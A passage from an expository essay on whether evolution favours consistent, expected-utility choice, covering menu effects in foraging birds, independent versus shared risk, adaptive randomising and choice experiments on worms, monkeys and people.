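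If the bird sees only the lizard and the moth, it should take the lizard. If the caterpillar is there too, it should take the moth and then the caterpillar, for a total surplus of 4. Adding the caterpillar reverses the bird's choice between the lizard and the moth, even though the bird doesn't pick the caterpillar first. *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (Nature News, 2014) reports that McNamara and his colleagues also found full cycles for particular nutritional values and probabilities of foods appearing or vanishing.

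Competition can produce cycles in choice even when the menu gives no information about the future. Suppose a bird chooses one of two perches and a rival takes the other. The north perch gives its holder an advantage over a bird on the east perch, east has an advantage over west, and west over north, so the bird should choose the first perch in each pair. Any fixed ranking would give the rival the advantage on at least one of these menus. The exploitation argument fails here because each perch's value depends on where the rival sits, so swapping perches does not simply exchange one fixed prize for another.

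### What counts as the same option

Gintis told Nature News that there was "nothing anomalous or even surprising" about the 2014 results. In his view, the choices seem to violate transitivity only because there are really more than three options. A forum discussion, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, likewise attributes the apparent inconsistency to models that oversimplify the animal's options.

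The two-day model shows what this objection achieves. Going to the thicket with the field to fall back on gives the bird a 0.80 chance of survival, while going there with only the hedge to fall back on gives it 0.52. If we describe these as two options, and do the same for the hedge, the bird's choices fit one ordering:

| Option, fully described | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- |
| Thicket, with the field as a fallback | 0.80 |
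| Field | 0.75 |
| Hedge, with the field as a fallback | 0.70 |
| Hedge, without the field as a fallback | 0.56 |
| Thicket, with only the hedge as a fallback | 0.52 |

The cycle has disappeared, and the new descriptions seem fair because the options differ in their consequences, but they weaken the test. There are eight possible patterns of picks from three pairs. If the thicket is the same option wherever it appears, six of these patterns fit a strict ranking, and the bird's is one of the two that don't. Under the fuller descriptions, only the field appears in more than one pair, so all eight patterns fit some ranking. An observer who saw only the three pairs would therefore have called the bird consistent whatever it picked.

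Grace reports an argument by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Even a creature that twitches on the ground maximises expected utility if it assigns a utility of 1 to whatever it actually does in each possible history of the world, and 0 to everything else. The exploitation argument fails for the same reason, because the bird that circled the three patches may have wanted exactly that tour. In Grace's example, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been cheated.

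Grace replies that consistency depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on its behaviour. Two couples sit in parked cars, one content to stay and the other arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a creature whose internal preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if an observer can invent a goal that fits its behaviour.

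This reply is more convincing for an agent that can revise its own preferences than for selection. Two birds with the same number of offspring are equally fit, no matter how much one bird's preferences conflict. And a plant that "chooses" when to germinate may have no internal preferences to examine.

Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that no set of choices is consistent or inconsistent in itself, and that we can judge it only by reference to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims or values. One of his examples is a guest who politely leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. In another, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine gives the invited person information about the acquaintance, just as the field gives the bird information about tomorrow.

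We find these choices sensible because we already know that people care about manners and about the company they keep. We could not learn from the choices alone which differences between menus matter. If we added a new concern every time someone seemed inconsistent, we could explain any pattern of choices.

For evolved animals, fitness can provide the outside standard that Sen thought necessary. An observer can treat two options as different only if the difference affects expected offspring, and can measure that effect without using the animal's choices. The fallback patch then counts as part of the option because it changes the bird's chance of survival. The colour of the leaves behind the thicket doesn't count unless it also affects survival. A bird that reversed its choice whenever the leaves changed colour would be inconsistent, even if a ranking of thickets by leaf colour fitted its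 behaviour.

This rule makes the claim testable again, but it also strengthens the claim. All eight patterns of picks from the fully described pairs are consistent with the bird having some ranking, but only one is consistent with it ranking options by survival. To test the stronger claim, the observer has to measure survival and can no longer infer the bird's values from choices alone.

The stronger claim also predicts what should happen in new conditions. Suppose the menu is the thicket and the field, and the field will still be available on the second day with probability k. If it isn't, the bird must fall back on the thicket. Choosing the thicket on the first day then gives a survival chance of

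0.2 + 0.8 × [0.75k + 0.2(1 − k)] = 0.36 + 0.44k.

The field still gives 0.75, so the bird should choose the thicket only when k is above about 0.89. If the bird keeps choosing the thicket when the field usually disappears overnight, the field's value as insurance cannot explain the choice. In Nature News, the behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty suggested a similar experiment, in which animals would learn to forage for items with different probabilities of disappearing and reappearing.

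A defender of the insurance explanation could reply that the bird's rule evolved where fields almost always last, and that the experiment was too unnatural to change its behaviour. This may be true, but showing it would require measuring how long feeding patches last in the wild, preferably before seeing the bird's choices. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) describes starlings that gave up food for information they could not use. The preference would be useful if the birds could act on the information, as a predator does when it abandons a chase it is sure to lose. Here too, researchers would need evidence from the wild, showing that starlings often can act on such information, before concluding that selection favoured the preference for this reason.

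## Risky options: when selection favours expected utility and when it does not

In the examples so far, the fittest choice could depend on the chooser's reserves or on the other options available. When an option's outcome is uncertain, the fittest choice can also depend on whether the individuals who take the same risk succeed and fail together. Under *independent risk*, chance determines each individual's outcome separately, as when a hawk catches one bird but not its neighbours. Under *shared risk*, everyone who takes the risk in a generation has the same outcome, as when a drought empties every nest in a valley. A bird may face the same odds in both cases, but its lineage will grow at different rates. Whether selection favours expected utility depends largely on whether the risk is independent or shared.

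### Independent risk

Suppose that birds with one choice rule always have 2 young, while birds with another rule take a gamble that yields either 1 young or an average of 3.5, with equal probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the birds reproduce asexually, breed once and die. If a million birds take the gamble independently, about half have 1 young and half average 3.5, so the next generation contains about 2.25 million. Good and bad luck cancel out within each generation, so the gambling lineage multiplies by about 2.25 each time, while the safe one multiplies by 2. If the two lineages start equal in number, the gamblers are more than ten times as numerous after 20 generations.

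In this case, selection favours the rule that gives the highest expected number of offspring, as Gintis assumed in his derivation. Robson and Robalino point out that the expected number of offspring from each amount of food then serves as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for food.

Okasha gives the example of an animal that can forage safely for 5 units of food or try for more in a place where a predator may interrupt it. The risky place yields 9 units if the predator stays away and 1 if it appears, with equal probability, so both places yield 5 units on average. If the number of offspring equals the square root of food, the safe place gives √5, or about 2.24, offspring and the risky one gives an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Selection favours the safe place because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. The gamble gives the same expected number of offspring as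 4 units for certain, so an observer could recover the square-root function from the animal's choices among suitable gambles.

This result requires a large population. In 1977 the population geneticist John Gillespie gave an approximation for smaller ones. If we scale offspring numbers so that their average is 1, an independent gamble lowers fitness by roughly its variance divided by the population size. The variance of the 3.5-or-1 gamble is about 0.31 on this scale, so the penalty is 3% among ten birds but only 0.003% among 10,000, which is too small for selection to act on.

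### Noisy choices and apparent risk-seeking

Animals also make mistakes, and a recent simulation suggests that these can make selection favour a taste for risk. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) simulated agents that chose between pairs of gambles. Expected reward determined each type's fitness, so shared risk played no part. An agent valued each gamble by raising the size of its reward to a power ρ and multiplying the result by a possibly distorted probability. It picked the higher-valued gamble more reliably when the difference in value was larger.

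An agent that does not distort probabilities is risk-seeking if its ρ is above 1, so it prefers a 50% chance of 20 units to a certain 10. Wu and Pulcu let 1,000 randomly generated types compete for 100 generations in each of 10,000 environments. Most winners had ρ above 1, and the most successful type had a ρ of 1.88. Wu and Pulcu conclude that strong competition favours risky preferences.

But the winning type's choices were close to risk-neutral, because it also shrank probabilities, roughly by raising them to the power 1.86. Multiplying a reward raised to the power 1.88 by a probability raised to the power 1.86 gives nearly the same ranking as multiplying the reward by the probability. For example, by Wu and Pulcu's formulas, this type gives a value of about 283 both to a 25% chance of 80 units and to an 80% chance of 25 units, gambles that are each worth 20 units on average. The large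 exponents helped by stretching the differences between values, which made mistakes rarer. Wu and Pulcu themselves attribute the type's success to fewer poor choices.

In a smaller contest among 15 types, agents with a ρ of 1.5 and undistorted probabilities came to dominate when choices were very noisy, but risk-neutral agents did when choices were more reliable. The winner's ρ also tended to rise with the number of competing types, though with only eight data points this trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The simulation is therefore better evidence that selection favours accurate comparison of expected rewards than that it favours risk for its own sake.

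### Shared risk

Suppose instead that the weather determines the outcome of the 3.5-or-1 gamble for everyone at once, so that all the gamblers have 3.5 young in a good year and 1 in a bad year. Over one good year and one bad year, the gambling lineage multiplies by 3.5 × 1 = 3.5, while the safe lineage multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4. In the long run about half the years are good, so the gamblers' growth per generation is the *geometric mean* of the two outcomes, √3.5, or 1.87. This is less than the safe option's 2, so the gamble loses under shared risk, even though it wins under independent risk, where its growth per generation is 2.25.

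The gamblers still have more expected descendants, about 11 million per founder after 20 generations, compared with 1 million for the safe rule. But a few very lucky runs of weather account for most of that average. The gambling lineage has about a 25% chance of outnumbering the safe one after 20 generations, and less than one chance in 2,000 after 1,000. Expected offspring is therefore the wrong measure of a rule's success under shared risk, and the argument from selection to expected utility should be based on the long-run growth rate instead.

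Okasha, following the economist Arthur Robson, explains the result by looking at each lineage's share of the population. If the two lineages start out equal in size, the safe one makes up 36% of the population after a good year and 67% after a bad year. Its expected share is 52%, even though its expected number of young is lower than the risky lineage's.

Most real risks are partly shared. A hard winter kills more birds than a mild one, but not all of them. In 1995 and 1996, the biologist John McNamara and Robson analysed the general case. Let p(s) be the probability of a year of type s, and let r(s) be the average number of offspring that a rule's carriers have in such a year. Selection favours the rule with the highest value of

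Σₛ p(s) ln r(s).

We average over independent risk inside r(s), before taking the logarithm, and over shared risk afterwards. The table applies the formula to the gamble, with good and bad years equally likely.

| Gamblers who have 3.5 young in a good year | Gamblers who have 3.5 young in a bad year | Growth per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 2.16 |
| 91% | 9% | 2.00 |
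| 100% | 0% | 1.87 |

In every row, the gamble gives each bird an even chance of 3.5 young or 1. Yet it beats a certain 2 young in the first two rows, ties in the third and loses in the fourth. No utility function defined on a bird's own number of young could reproduce this, because it would give the gamble the same value in all four rows.

At either extreme, utility depends only on the number of the bird's own young. It equals that number when risk is purely independent, and the logarithm of that number when risk is purely shared. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility for money in 1738. Okasha notes that some later writers have taken the evolutionary result as support for Bernoulli's proposal, but replies that purely shared risk is a special case.

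Robson showed that selection can favour a different option from the one an individual should choose if it cares only about its own young. In the first option, everyone has 9 young or everyone has 1, with equal probability. In the second, each individual separately has an even chance of 8.5 or 1. An individual that cares only about its own young should take the first option, since it offers the same chance of 9 instead of 8.5 and is otherwise no worse. But the first option's growth rate is 3 and the second's is 4.75, so selection favours individuals that take the second.

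Selection can also favour choices that violate the independence axiom. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common. Option A yields 3.5 young in wet years and 1 in dry years, option C does the reverse, and option B always yields 2. A lineage that takes B outgrows one that takes A, with a long-run growth rate of 2 against 1.87. Now suppose each bird tosses its own coin, taking C on heads and its original option on tails. The A lineage then averages 2.25 young in every year, while the B lineage averages 1.5 in wet years and 2.75 in dry ones, for a growth rate of 2.03. Mixing both options with C at the same odds has reversed their order, which violates independence.

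Robson and Robalino consider a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of striking in any year and kills 97% of the population when it does. It adds about one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death, but it lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Individuals that judged the catastrophe only by their own risk of death would greatly underestimate its effect on their lineage.

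### Randomising

The coin-tossing birds did well because half of them were always in the right place. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan called this *adaptive coin-flipping* in 1982. Suppose that 70% of years are wet. One nest site yields 2 young in wet years and none in dry years, and the other yields 2 in dry years and none in wet ones. A lineage that always uses the wet-year site dies out in the first dry year. If each bird instead uses that site with probability q, the lineage multiplies by 2q in wet years and 2(1 − q) in dry ones, and its long-run growth rate is

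0.7 ln(2q) + 0.3 ln(2(1 − q)).

The slope is 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.7. The best lineage therefore sends 70% of its birds to the wet-year site and 30% to the dry-year site, and grows by about 8.6% per generation. A lineage that split evenly would stay the same size, and one that sent 90% to the wet-year site would shrink by about 7% per generation.

A bird that picks the dry-year site has 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 expected young, compared with 1.4 at the other site. Its choice follows the best available rule, but an observer would be wrong to infer that the dry-year site offered this bird more expected young. In the mixed equilibria described earlier, by contrast, every option in use gave the individual the same payoff.

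Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated a similar choice in which 75% of days are sunny and the right nest site yields three offspring. Each of five lineages started with ten individuals. After 13 generations, the lineage that always chose the sunny-day site had almost 16 million members, about 500 times as many as the lineage that chose it 75% of the time. It rained in generation 14, and the larger lineage died out. By generation 25, the 75% lineage had 174 million members, and a lineage that chose the sunny-day site 90% of the time had 7 million. Judging the rules by lineage size at generation 13 would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which was fittest.

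The proportions match the probabilities only because the wrong site yields nothing. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, derive a general condition. If a lineage always takes option a, having a few members switch to b helps when the ratio of b's offspring to a's, averaged over years, is greater than 1. Randomising is best when this condition holds for switching in both directions. In the nesting example, if the wrong site yielded 1 young instead of none, the average ratio for switching to the dry-year site would be 0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95, so every bird should use the wet-year site. Some birds should use the dry-year site only if the wrong site yields fewer than about 0.86 young.

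The same test changes the conclusion about the shared 3.5-or-1 gamble. A lineage that always takes the safe 2 outgrows one that always gambles. But the ratio of the gamble's young to the safe option's young averages (1.75 + 0.5)/2 = 1.125, which is above 1, so a few gamblers would help the safe lineage. The best rule gambles one time in three and grows by a factor of 2.04, faster than either pure rule.

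Randomising is also a response to being unable to predict conditions. If clouds in early spring reliably predicted the year's rain, every bird could use the right site, and the lineage would double each year instead of growing by 8.6%. Robson and Robalino prove more generally that a type able to respond to such a signal outgrows one that cannot. An observer would therefore have to establish what an animal could have predicted before concluding that selection favoured randomising in it.

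### Offspring relative to the rest of the population

We can recover expected utility if we measure each individual's offspring relative to the population average. Alan Grafen (1999) and Philip Curry (2001) made this argument, building on McNamara's work. In the nesting example, a population that splits 70 to 30 averages 1.4 young per bird in wet years and 0.6 in dry ones. Two young are therefore worth more in a dry year, when other birds have fewer on average.

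| Year | Probability | Population average | Relative young at the wet-year site | Relative young at the dry-year site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2/1.4 = 1.43 | 0 |
| Dry | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 2/0.6 = 3.33 |
| Expected value | | | 1 | 1 |

Both sites score 1. A bird that maximised its expected relative number of young would be indifferent between them, so picking the dry-year site no longer looks like a mistake. If 80% of the population used the wet-year site, that site would score 0.875 and the dry-year site 1.5. Such birds would then favour the dry-year site, which would move the population back towards the 70–30 split.

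However, expected relative offspring doesn't explain why each bird randomises. In a population that splits 70 to 30, a rare lineage that always used the wet-year site would also score 1, but it would die out in the first dry year. The measure identifies the right mix for the population, but selection favours lineages that randomise because their long-run growth rate is higher.

It is also debatable whether a utility that depends on other birds' offspring supports the original argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow an outcome to include what happens to others. The new description is also not an arbitrary way to excuse inconsistent choices, since a biologist can measure the population average without watching the individual choose. But the value of the same brood now depends on other birds' behaviour. Two young in a wet year are worth 1.43 when 70% of the population uses the wet-year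 site and 1.25 when 80% does. An observer would have to know the population's average in every kind of year before inferring anything from a bird's choice. The new description therefore supports the claim that evolved individuals behave as if they maximised expected utility, but not that their choices alone reveal the utilities.

Okasha objects that an animal could hardly keep track of its success relative to others. He compares the problem with cooperation between relatives. A person who cares only about their own payoff may do best by refusing to cooperate, but selection can produce people who care about their relatives, and cooperation then becomes rational. Selection could similarly restore expected-utility maximisation by making individuals care about how many offspring they have relative to others, but they would have to know how many others have. He thinks selection may only make animals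 care about how many young they themselves have, or about things that lead to having young, such as food and sex. If so, we should expect them to violate expected utility.

This underrates simpler mechanisms. In a case like the nesting example, a seed that germinated with probability 0.7 whatever the weather would follow the best rule without tracking anything or caring about its offspring. We could then describe the seed's behaviour in terms of relative fitness, but relative fitness would play no part in producing it.

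### Okasha's case for non-expected utility

Okasha proposes that evolution is more closely linked to *non-expected utility theories*, which drop or weaken the independence axiom. Many of these theories still weight each outcome's utility, but the weight need not equal the outcome's probability. His *Rational Choice, Risk Aversion, And Evolution* (2007) had already distinguished two evolutionary reasons for caution, and the 2011 paper uses this distinction to connect evolution with Allais's criticism of expected utility.

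Allais held that people can turn down a gamble either because extra money matters less to them the more they have or because they dislike risk itself. In an example Okasha takes from the philosopher Bengt Hansson, a professional gambler who doesn't fear risk prefers one copy of a book to a coin toss for three copies or none, because he has no use for a second copy. Orthodox theory represents both motives by the curvature of the utility function, whereas Allais wanted to keep them separate.

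A similar distinction applies in evolution. If offspring number is proportional to food and the risk is independent, the earlier gamble between 9 units of food and 1 is worth the same as a certain 5 units. If the risk is independent but offspring number is the square root of food, the gamble is worth 4 units, because of diminishing returns. If offspring number is proportional to food but the risk is shared, it is worth only 3 units, because selection penalises the variability itself.

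An observer cannot always tell the two reasons apart. Suppose an animal is indifferent between the gamble and 4 units for certain. The square-root function under independent risk would explain this, but so would proportional returns with partly shared risk, if 87.5% of those who take the gamble get 9 units in good years and 12.5% do in bad years. The carriers then average 8 offspring in good years and 2 in bad years, which gives a geometric mean of 4.

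Okasha's other main argument comes from McNamara's mathematics. To calculate the expected relative number of offspring, we divide the offspring in each kind of year by the population average for that year. We get the same ranking if we divide the probability of each kind of year by that average instead. In the nesting example, the weights are 0.7/1.4 = 0.5 for wet years and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for dry ones. A bird that treated the two as equally likely would expect the same number of young at either site, and so would be indifferent between them. Selection thus maximises a weighted average in which years that are bad for the population get more weight than their probability. Many non-expected utility theories share this form.

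McNamara's weights only partly resemble those in the best-known theories of human choice. His depend on how well the rest of the population is doing, while those in the theories of human choice depend on the probabilities of a person's own outcomes and sometimes on how those outcomes rank. Okasha also accepts that the division can be read either way. Robson finds a violation of expected utility because he counts an individual's own offspring as the outcome, and Curry finds none because he counts relative offspring. As further support, Okasha cites experiments in which rats violated the independence axiom in much the same way as people, but he leaves open whether evolution can explain the particular violations.

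Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, connect evolution with *rank-dependent expected utility*, a theory in which the weight on each outcome depends on its rank from best to worst. A pessimistic chooser gives the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities warrant. Price and Jones argue that such pessimism evolves in fluctuating environments because growth is multiplicative, so one disastrous period can cancel many good ones. Among herders in northern Kenya, for example, goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, yet households prefer mixed herds. A household with mostly camels has a nearly 70% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4% for one with only goats.

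For the shared 3.5-or-1 gamble, a bird that gave the good outcome a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.5 would value the gamble at its geometric mean, 1.87. It would correctly prefer a certain 2 if those were its only two options. But it would also reject the gamble under independent risk, where the gamble is worth 2.25. Price and Jones accept that the best degree of pessimism depends on the environment. An animal that faces both kinds of risk would need to distinguish them, and it cannot do that with a weighting based only on its own odds.

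Whether any of this explains human attitudes to risk is a separate dispute. Armin Schulz's *Risky business* (2008), a reply to Okasha's 2007 paper, takes up that subject. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, describes a fourfold pattern in which people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely, and to seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss likely. *The Evolutionary Explanation of What?* argues that the evidence does not show this pattern to be universal. If it varies between populations, an evolutionary explanation would have to account for the variation too.

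### Continuous time

The penalty on shared risk might also come from the assumption that whole generations breed at once. In 2013 the economists Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes analysed populations in which births and deaths happen continuously and do not depend on age. Suppose such a population grows at 6% a year in good conditions and 0% in bad ones, with each occurring half the time on average. Its long-run growth rate is 3%, the same as under steady 3% growth, even though everyone shares the risk.

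Suppose a population grows by 20% or 0% each year with equal probability. Its geometric mean growth factor is 1.0954, which is 0.0046 below the arithmetic mean of 1.1. Now divide the year into ten steps, each with growth of 2% or 0%. The shortfall is about 0.00005 per step, or 0.0005 over the year, and it approaches zero as the steps get shorter. A large shared gamble on a single brood lowers long-run growth because the whole lineage takes it in one step.

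Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson replied in 2019 that the result depends on ignoring age. In most species, the young must grow up before they can breed. Once birth or death rates depend on age, independent and shared risk generally have different effects again, even in continuous time. If every individual breeds at the same age, the continuous model gives essentially the same results as the generation-by-generation model. Robson and Samuelson also found exceptions in which selection does not favour independent risk over comparable shared risk.

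Which model applies therefore depends on the species. An annual plant that sets all its seed in one season is close to Robson's original model, while bacteria that can divide again soon after dividing are closer to Robatto and Szentes's.

### Experiments on people

Robson and Robalino argue that theory alone cannot settle whether people distinguish the two kinds of risk, and describe experiments that Ryan Oprea and Robalino published in 2024. Oprea and Robalino first proved that selection should make people dislike having their own consumption rise and fall with everyone else's if shared risk in offspring is a disadvantage, but that people should not care if it is neutral, as in Robatto and Szentes's model.

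In the basic task, a subject decides how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fires at a random height. If it misses the stack, the subject earns a fixed sum per box, and if it hits, she earns nothing. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25 boxes, and a more cautious one would stack fewer. Subjects did this task alone, and some also did a version in which their choice set the height of 30 other people's stacks and one laser fired at all 31 stacks. For any height, the subject's own chances and earnings were the same in both versions.

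Subjects stacked 19.5 boxes on average when alone. Oprea and Robalino measured risk attitudes by assuming that the utility of x dollars is x to the power r, where a smaller r means more caution. The average r was 0.738 in the solitary task and fell by a statistically significant 0.0118 in the group task. Robson and Robalino compare this fall with the difference between men and women. But under this utility function, it would lead a subject with an r near the average to lower her stack by only about a fifth of a box.

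Subjects may also have been more cautious because they disliked gambling with other people's money. To address this, Oprea and Robalino added two treatments in which each subject chose only for herself but her earnings were still correlated with others'. Robson and Robalino take the experiments to confirm that people are more averse to shared risk. The link to evolution is still indirect, because the theory concerns risks shared with a large population, and 31 people in a laboratory are a negligible part of one. For the theory to explain their choices, the subjects would have to be applying a general habit of avoiding shared risk to a small group.

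Other experimenters have looked for the randomising that shared risk can favour. People predicting tosses of a biased coin often guess heads in about the same proportion as it comes up, a tendency called *probability matching*. If heads comes up 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while matching is right only 58% of the time. Researchers have also reported matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates.

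Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, tested whether matching varies with payoffs as Brennan and Lo's model predicts. They asked 82 volunteers to guess, 200 times each, which of two film stars would appear on a screen. One star appeared 70% of the time. Some volunteers earned two virtual dollars for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If those payoffs were offspring and the risk were shared, the fastest-growing lineage would guess the more common star 70% of the time. Other volunteers earned two virtual dollars for a correct guess and one for a wrong one. Under the same assumptions, the fastest-growing lineage would then always guess that star.

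The volunteers did randomise more when a wrong guess earned nothing. Stronger incentives don't easily explain this, because a correct guess earned two extra dollars in that condition and only one in the other, so randomising cost more. But the risk in the game was independent, so randomising could not help anyone. Lo and colleagues suggest that the volunteers applied a habit formed under shared risk.

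Their results also suggest a more ordinary explanation. Volunteers randomised more if they said they had found a pattern in the sequence, which had none, or if they had taken classes in probability and statistics. Lo and colleagues suggest that these people may have been trying to beat the game. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing volunteers how a computer draws each picture, so that they had no reason to look for patterns, and checking whether the difference between the payoff conditions remained.

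## Experiments that test animals for consistent choice

Evolutionary theory predicts consistent choice in some conditions and inconsistent choice in others, so only experiments can show what animals do. In the experiments described here, worms, flies, mice and monkeys mostly chose consistently from simple menus. Several kinds of animal were less consistent when experimenters added a third option or combined two rewards in one option. But an inconsistent animal could pass some of these tests more easily than others.

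### How a test works

Animals rarely choose the same way every time, so experimenters repeat each choice. If a bird picks beetles over seeds in 15 of 20 trials, the observer can record a preference, because random choice would give such a lopsided result only about 4% of the time. Twelve out of 20 would not be evidence of a preference. Repetition also helps observers avoid mistaking occasional errors for an inconsistent ranking. Suppose a bird ranks three foods consistently but picks the higher-ranked food in each pair only 70% of the time. If it chooses once from each of the three pairs, its choices will form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) 21% of the time, almost as often as the 25% expected from random choice.

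Experimenters therefore define transitivity in terms of proportions. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that an animal that usually picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C more than half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. An animal that picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 75% of the time passes the weak test but fails the strong one, because 75% is below 80%.

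In a budget test, an animal divides a fixed budget between two goods at several prices, and researchers check its choices against Afriat's condition. A count of violations doesn't show how serious they are, so Afriat also proposed an *efficiency index*, which is 1 for fully consistent choices. The earlier shopper, who faced swapped prices for bread and apples in her second week, spent £10 each week when she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. Her index is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we treat each purchase as evidence only about baskets that would have cost less than 80% of what she spent.

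A high score means little if the test could hardly have produced a low one. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an inconsistent chooser, usually one that chooses at random. If the shopper had divided her money at random, she would have contradicted herself only if she spent more than two-thirds of it on the more expensive food in both weeks, which happens one time in nine. With ten separate pairs of budgets like these, she would contradict herself at least once about 69% of the time. If one budget let her buy everything the other did and more, no pair of choices could violate the condition and the test would have no power.

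Even a powerful test of this kind can miss some thoughtless behaviour. A shopper who ignored prices and always spent half her money on bread and half on apples would pass every time, because her choices maximise the number of loaves multiplied by the number of apples. An animal that spent half its time at each of two dishes, whatever was in them, would pass for the same reason.

### Budgets for worms and bundles for monkeys

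In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) gave a budget test to a worm with only 302 neurons. They clamped each worm at the boundary between two streams of bacteria, where it could swing its head into either. Worms grow faster on one of the two foods. The worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and the researchers used electrodes to count these contractions, called pumps, for 12 minutes. They treated pumps as the worm's money. Doubling the bacteria in a stream doubled the amount the worm swallowed per pump, which halved the price of that food.

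Worms differ in how often they pump, so Katzen and colleagues measured the share of each worm's pumps that went to each food. They tested worms that had previously fed on both foods and worms that had not, at seven price ratios, with an average of about 15 worms per group at each ratio. Both groups' choices met the conditions for utility maximisation. The worms divided their pumps differently when the prices changed, so they weren't just drifting between the streams. However, the statistical analysis treats the worms at different prices as separate samples, so the consistency result applies to the average worm. Individual worms might choose inconsistently in ways that averaging hides.

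Monkeys make enough choices for experimenters to test each animal separately. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* describes experiments in which two macaques chose between bundles of the same two drinks. Suppose one bundle has 0.4 ml of juice and 0.2 ml of water. The experimenter offers a second bundle with 0.2 ml of juice and varies the amount of water until the monkey picks the two bundles equally often. If this happens at 0.5 ml of water, both bundles lie on one *indifference curve*, a line connecting bundles that the monkey values equally.

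A curve drawn through a monkey's choices will fit those choices, so testing it requires other choices. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* lists tests that are practical with monkeys. One tests the curves on bundles that weren't used to draw them. Another checks transitivity among bundles on different curves where neither bundle has more of both drinks, so that a monkey can't pass just by preferring more. *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* cites the work on bundles as evidence that monkeys' preferences over them are well ordered. This supports a goal function that trades one drink against another, at least for the amounts offered.

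### Gambles for juice

Expected utility also requires continuity and independence, which experimenters can test only with risky options. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, trained four macaques to read pictures that showed amounts of fruit juice and the probability of getting them. They first tested transitivity with 141 sets of three guaranteed amounts. The monkeys' choices satisfied weak transitivity in all 141 sets and strong transitivity in 125. This was an easy test, since any monkey that could tell the amounts apart and preferred more juice would satisfy weak transitivity.

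In the continuity test, a monkey might choose between 0.3 ml for certain and a gamble that yields either 0.5 ml or 0.1 ml. The experimenter varies the chance of the larger amount from 10% to 90%. Continuity predicts that the monkey will take the certain amount when that chance is low, take the gamble when it is high, and be indifferent at a single point in between. A monkey that looked only at the largest amount on offer would fail the test, because it would take the gamble even at 10%. All four monkeys chose as continuity predicts. Two of them also faced versions in which gambles replaced the middle amount (0.3 ml here) or all three amounts.

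Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can strictly refute continuity, because the point of indifference might lie at a probability smaller than any tested. The monkeys were also likely to satisfy continuity because they were gambling for less than a millilitre of juice, whereas the usual counterexamples involve outcomes of vastly different value, such as a small prize and death.

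Animals' choices have fit independence less well. Suppose a monkey prefers 0.3 ml for certain to an 80% chance of 0.4 ml. It should then also prefer a 25% chance of 0.3 ml to a 20% chance of 0.4 ml, because the second pair mixes each option in the first with a 75% chance of nothing. This is a *common ratio* test. A *common consequence* test instead changes an outcome that both gambles share, which should not affect the choice between them. In *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices in both kinds of test. They rarely reversed a preference, but the strength of their preferences often changed substantially.

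A monkey that obeys expected utility but makes random errors could also show such changes. Dividing every probability by four divides the difference in expected utility between the two options by four, which makes errors more common. Under a standard model of these errors, a monkey that picked the better option 73% of the time in the first pair would pick it only 56% of the time in the second. The common consequence test avoids this problem, because changing a shared outcome leaves the difference in expected utility the same.

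*Risky choice* also found that a model in which monkeys distort probabilities fitted their choices better than expected utility did. The changes in preference were similar in frequency and strength to those reported for people. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) also found that the two species made comparable risky choices. The continuity results support a numerical scale of value, but the independence results suggest that monkeys don't weight each outcome by its exact probability.

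### When a third option changes the choice

The worm species that passed the budget test can choose inconsistently between smells. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish and counted how many went to each of two options. They tested 378 pairs of options, drawn from various doses of seven attractive chemicals and a blank. In more than 85% of pairs, most worms went to the option that had attracted more worms when tested against the blank.

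Iwanir and colleagues could classify 243 sets of three chemicals with confidence, and only 3% of these produced circular preferences, far below the 25% expected by chance. But in one set, the worms reliably preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. To check whether this circle came from a mixture of worms with different rankings, the experimenters retested the few that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. These worms now preferred diacetyl, which makes such a mixture unlikely.

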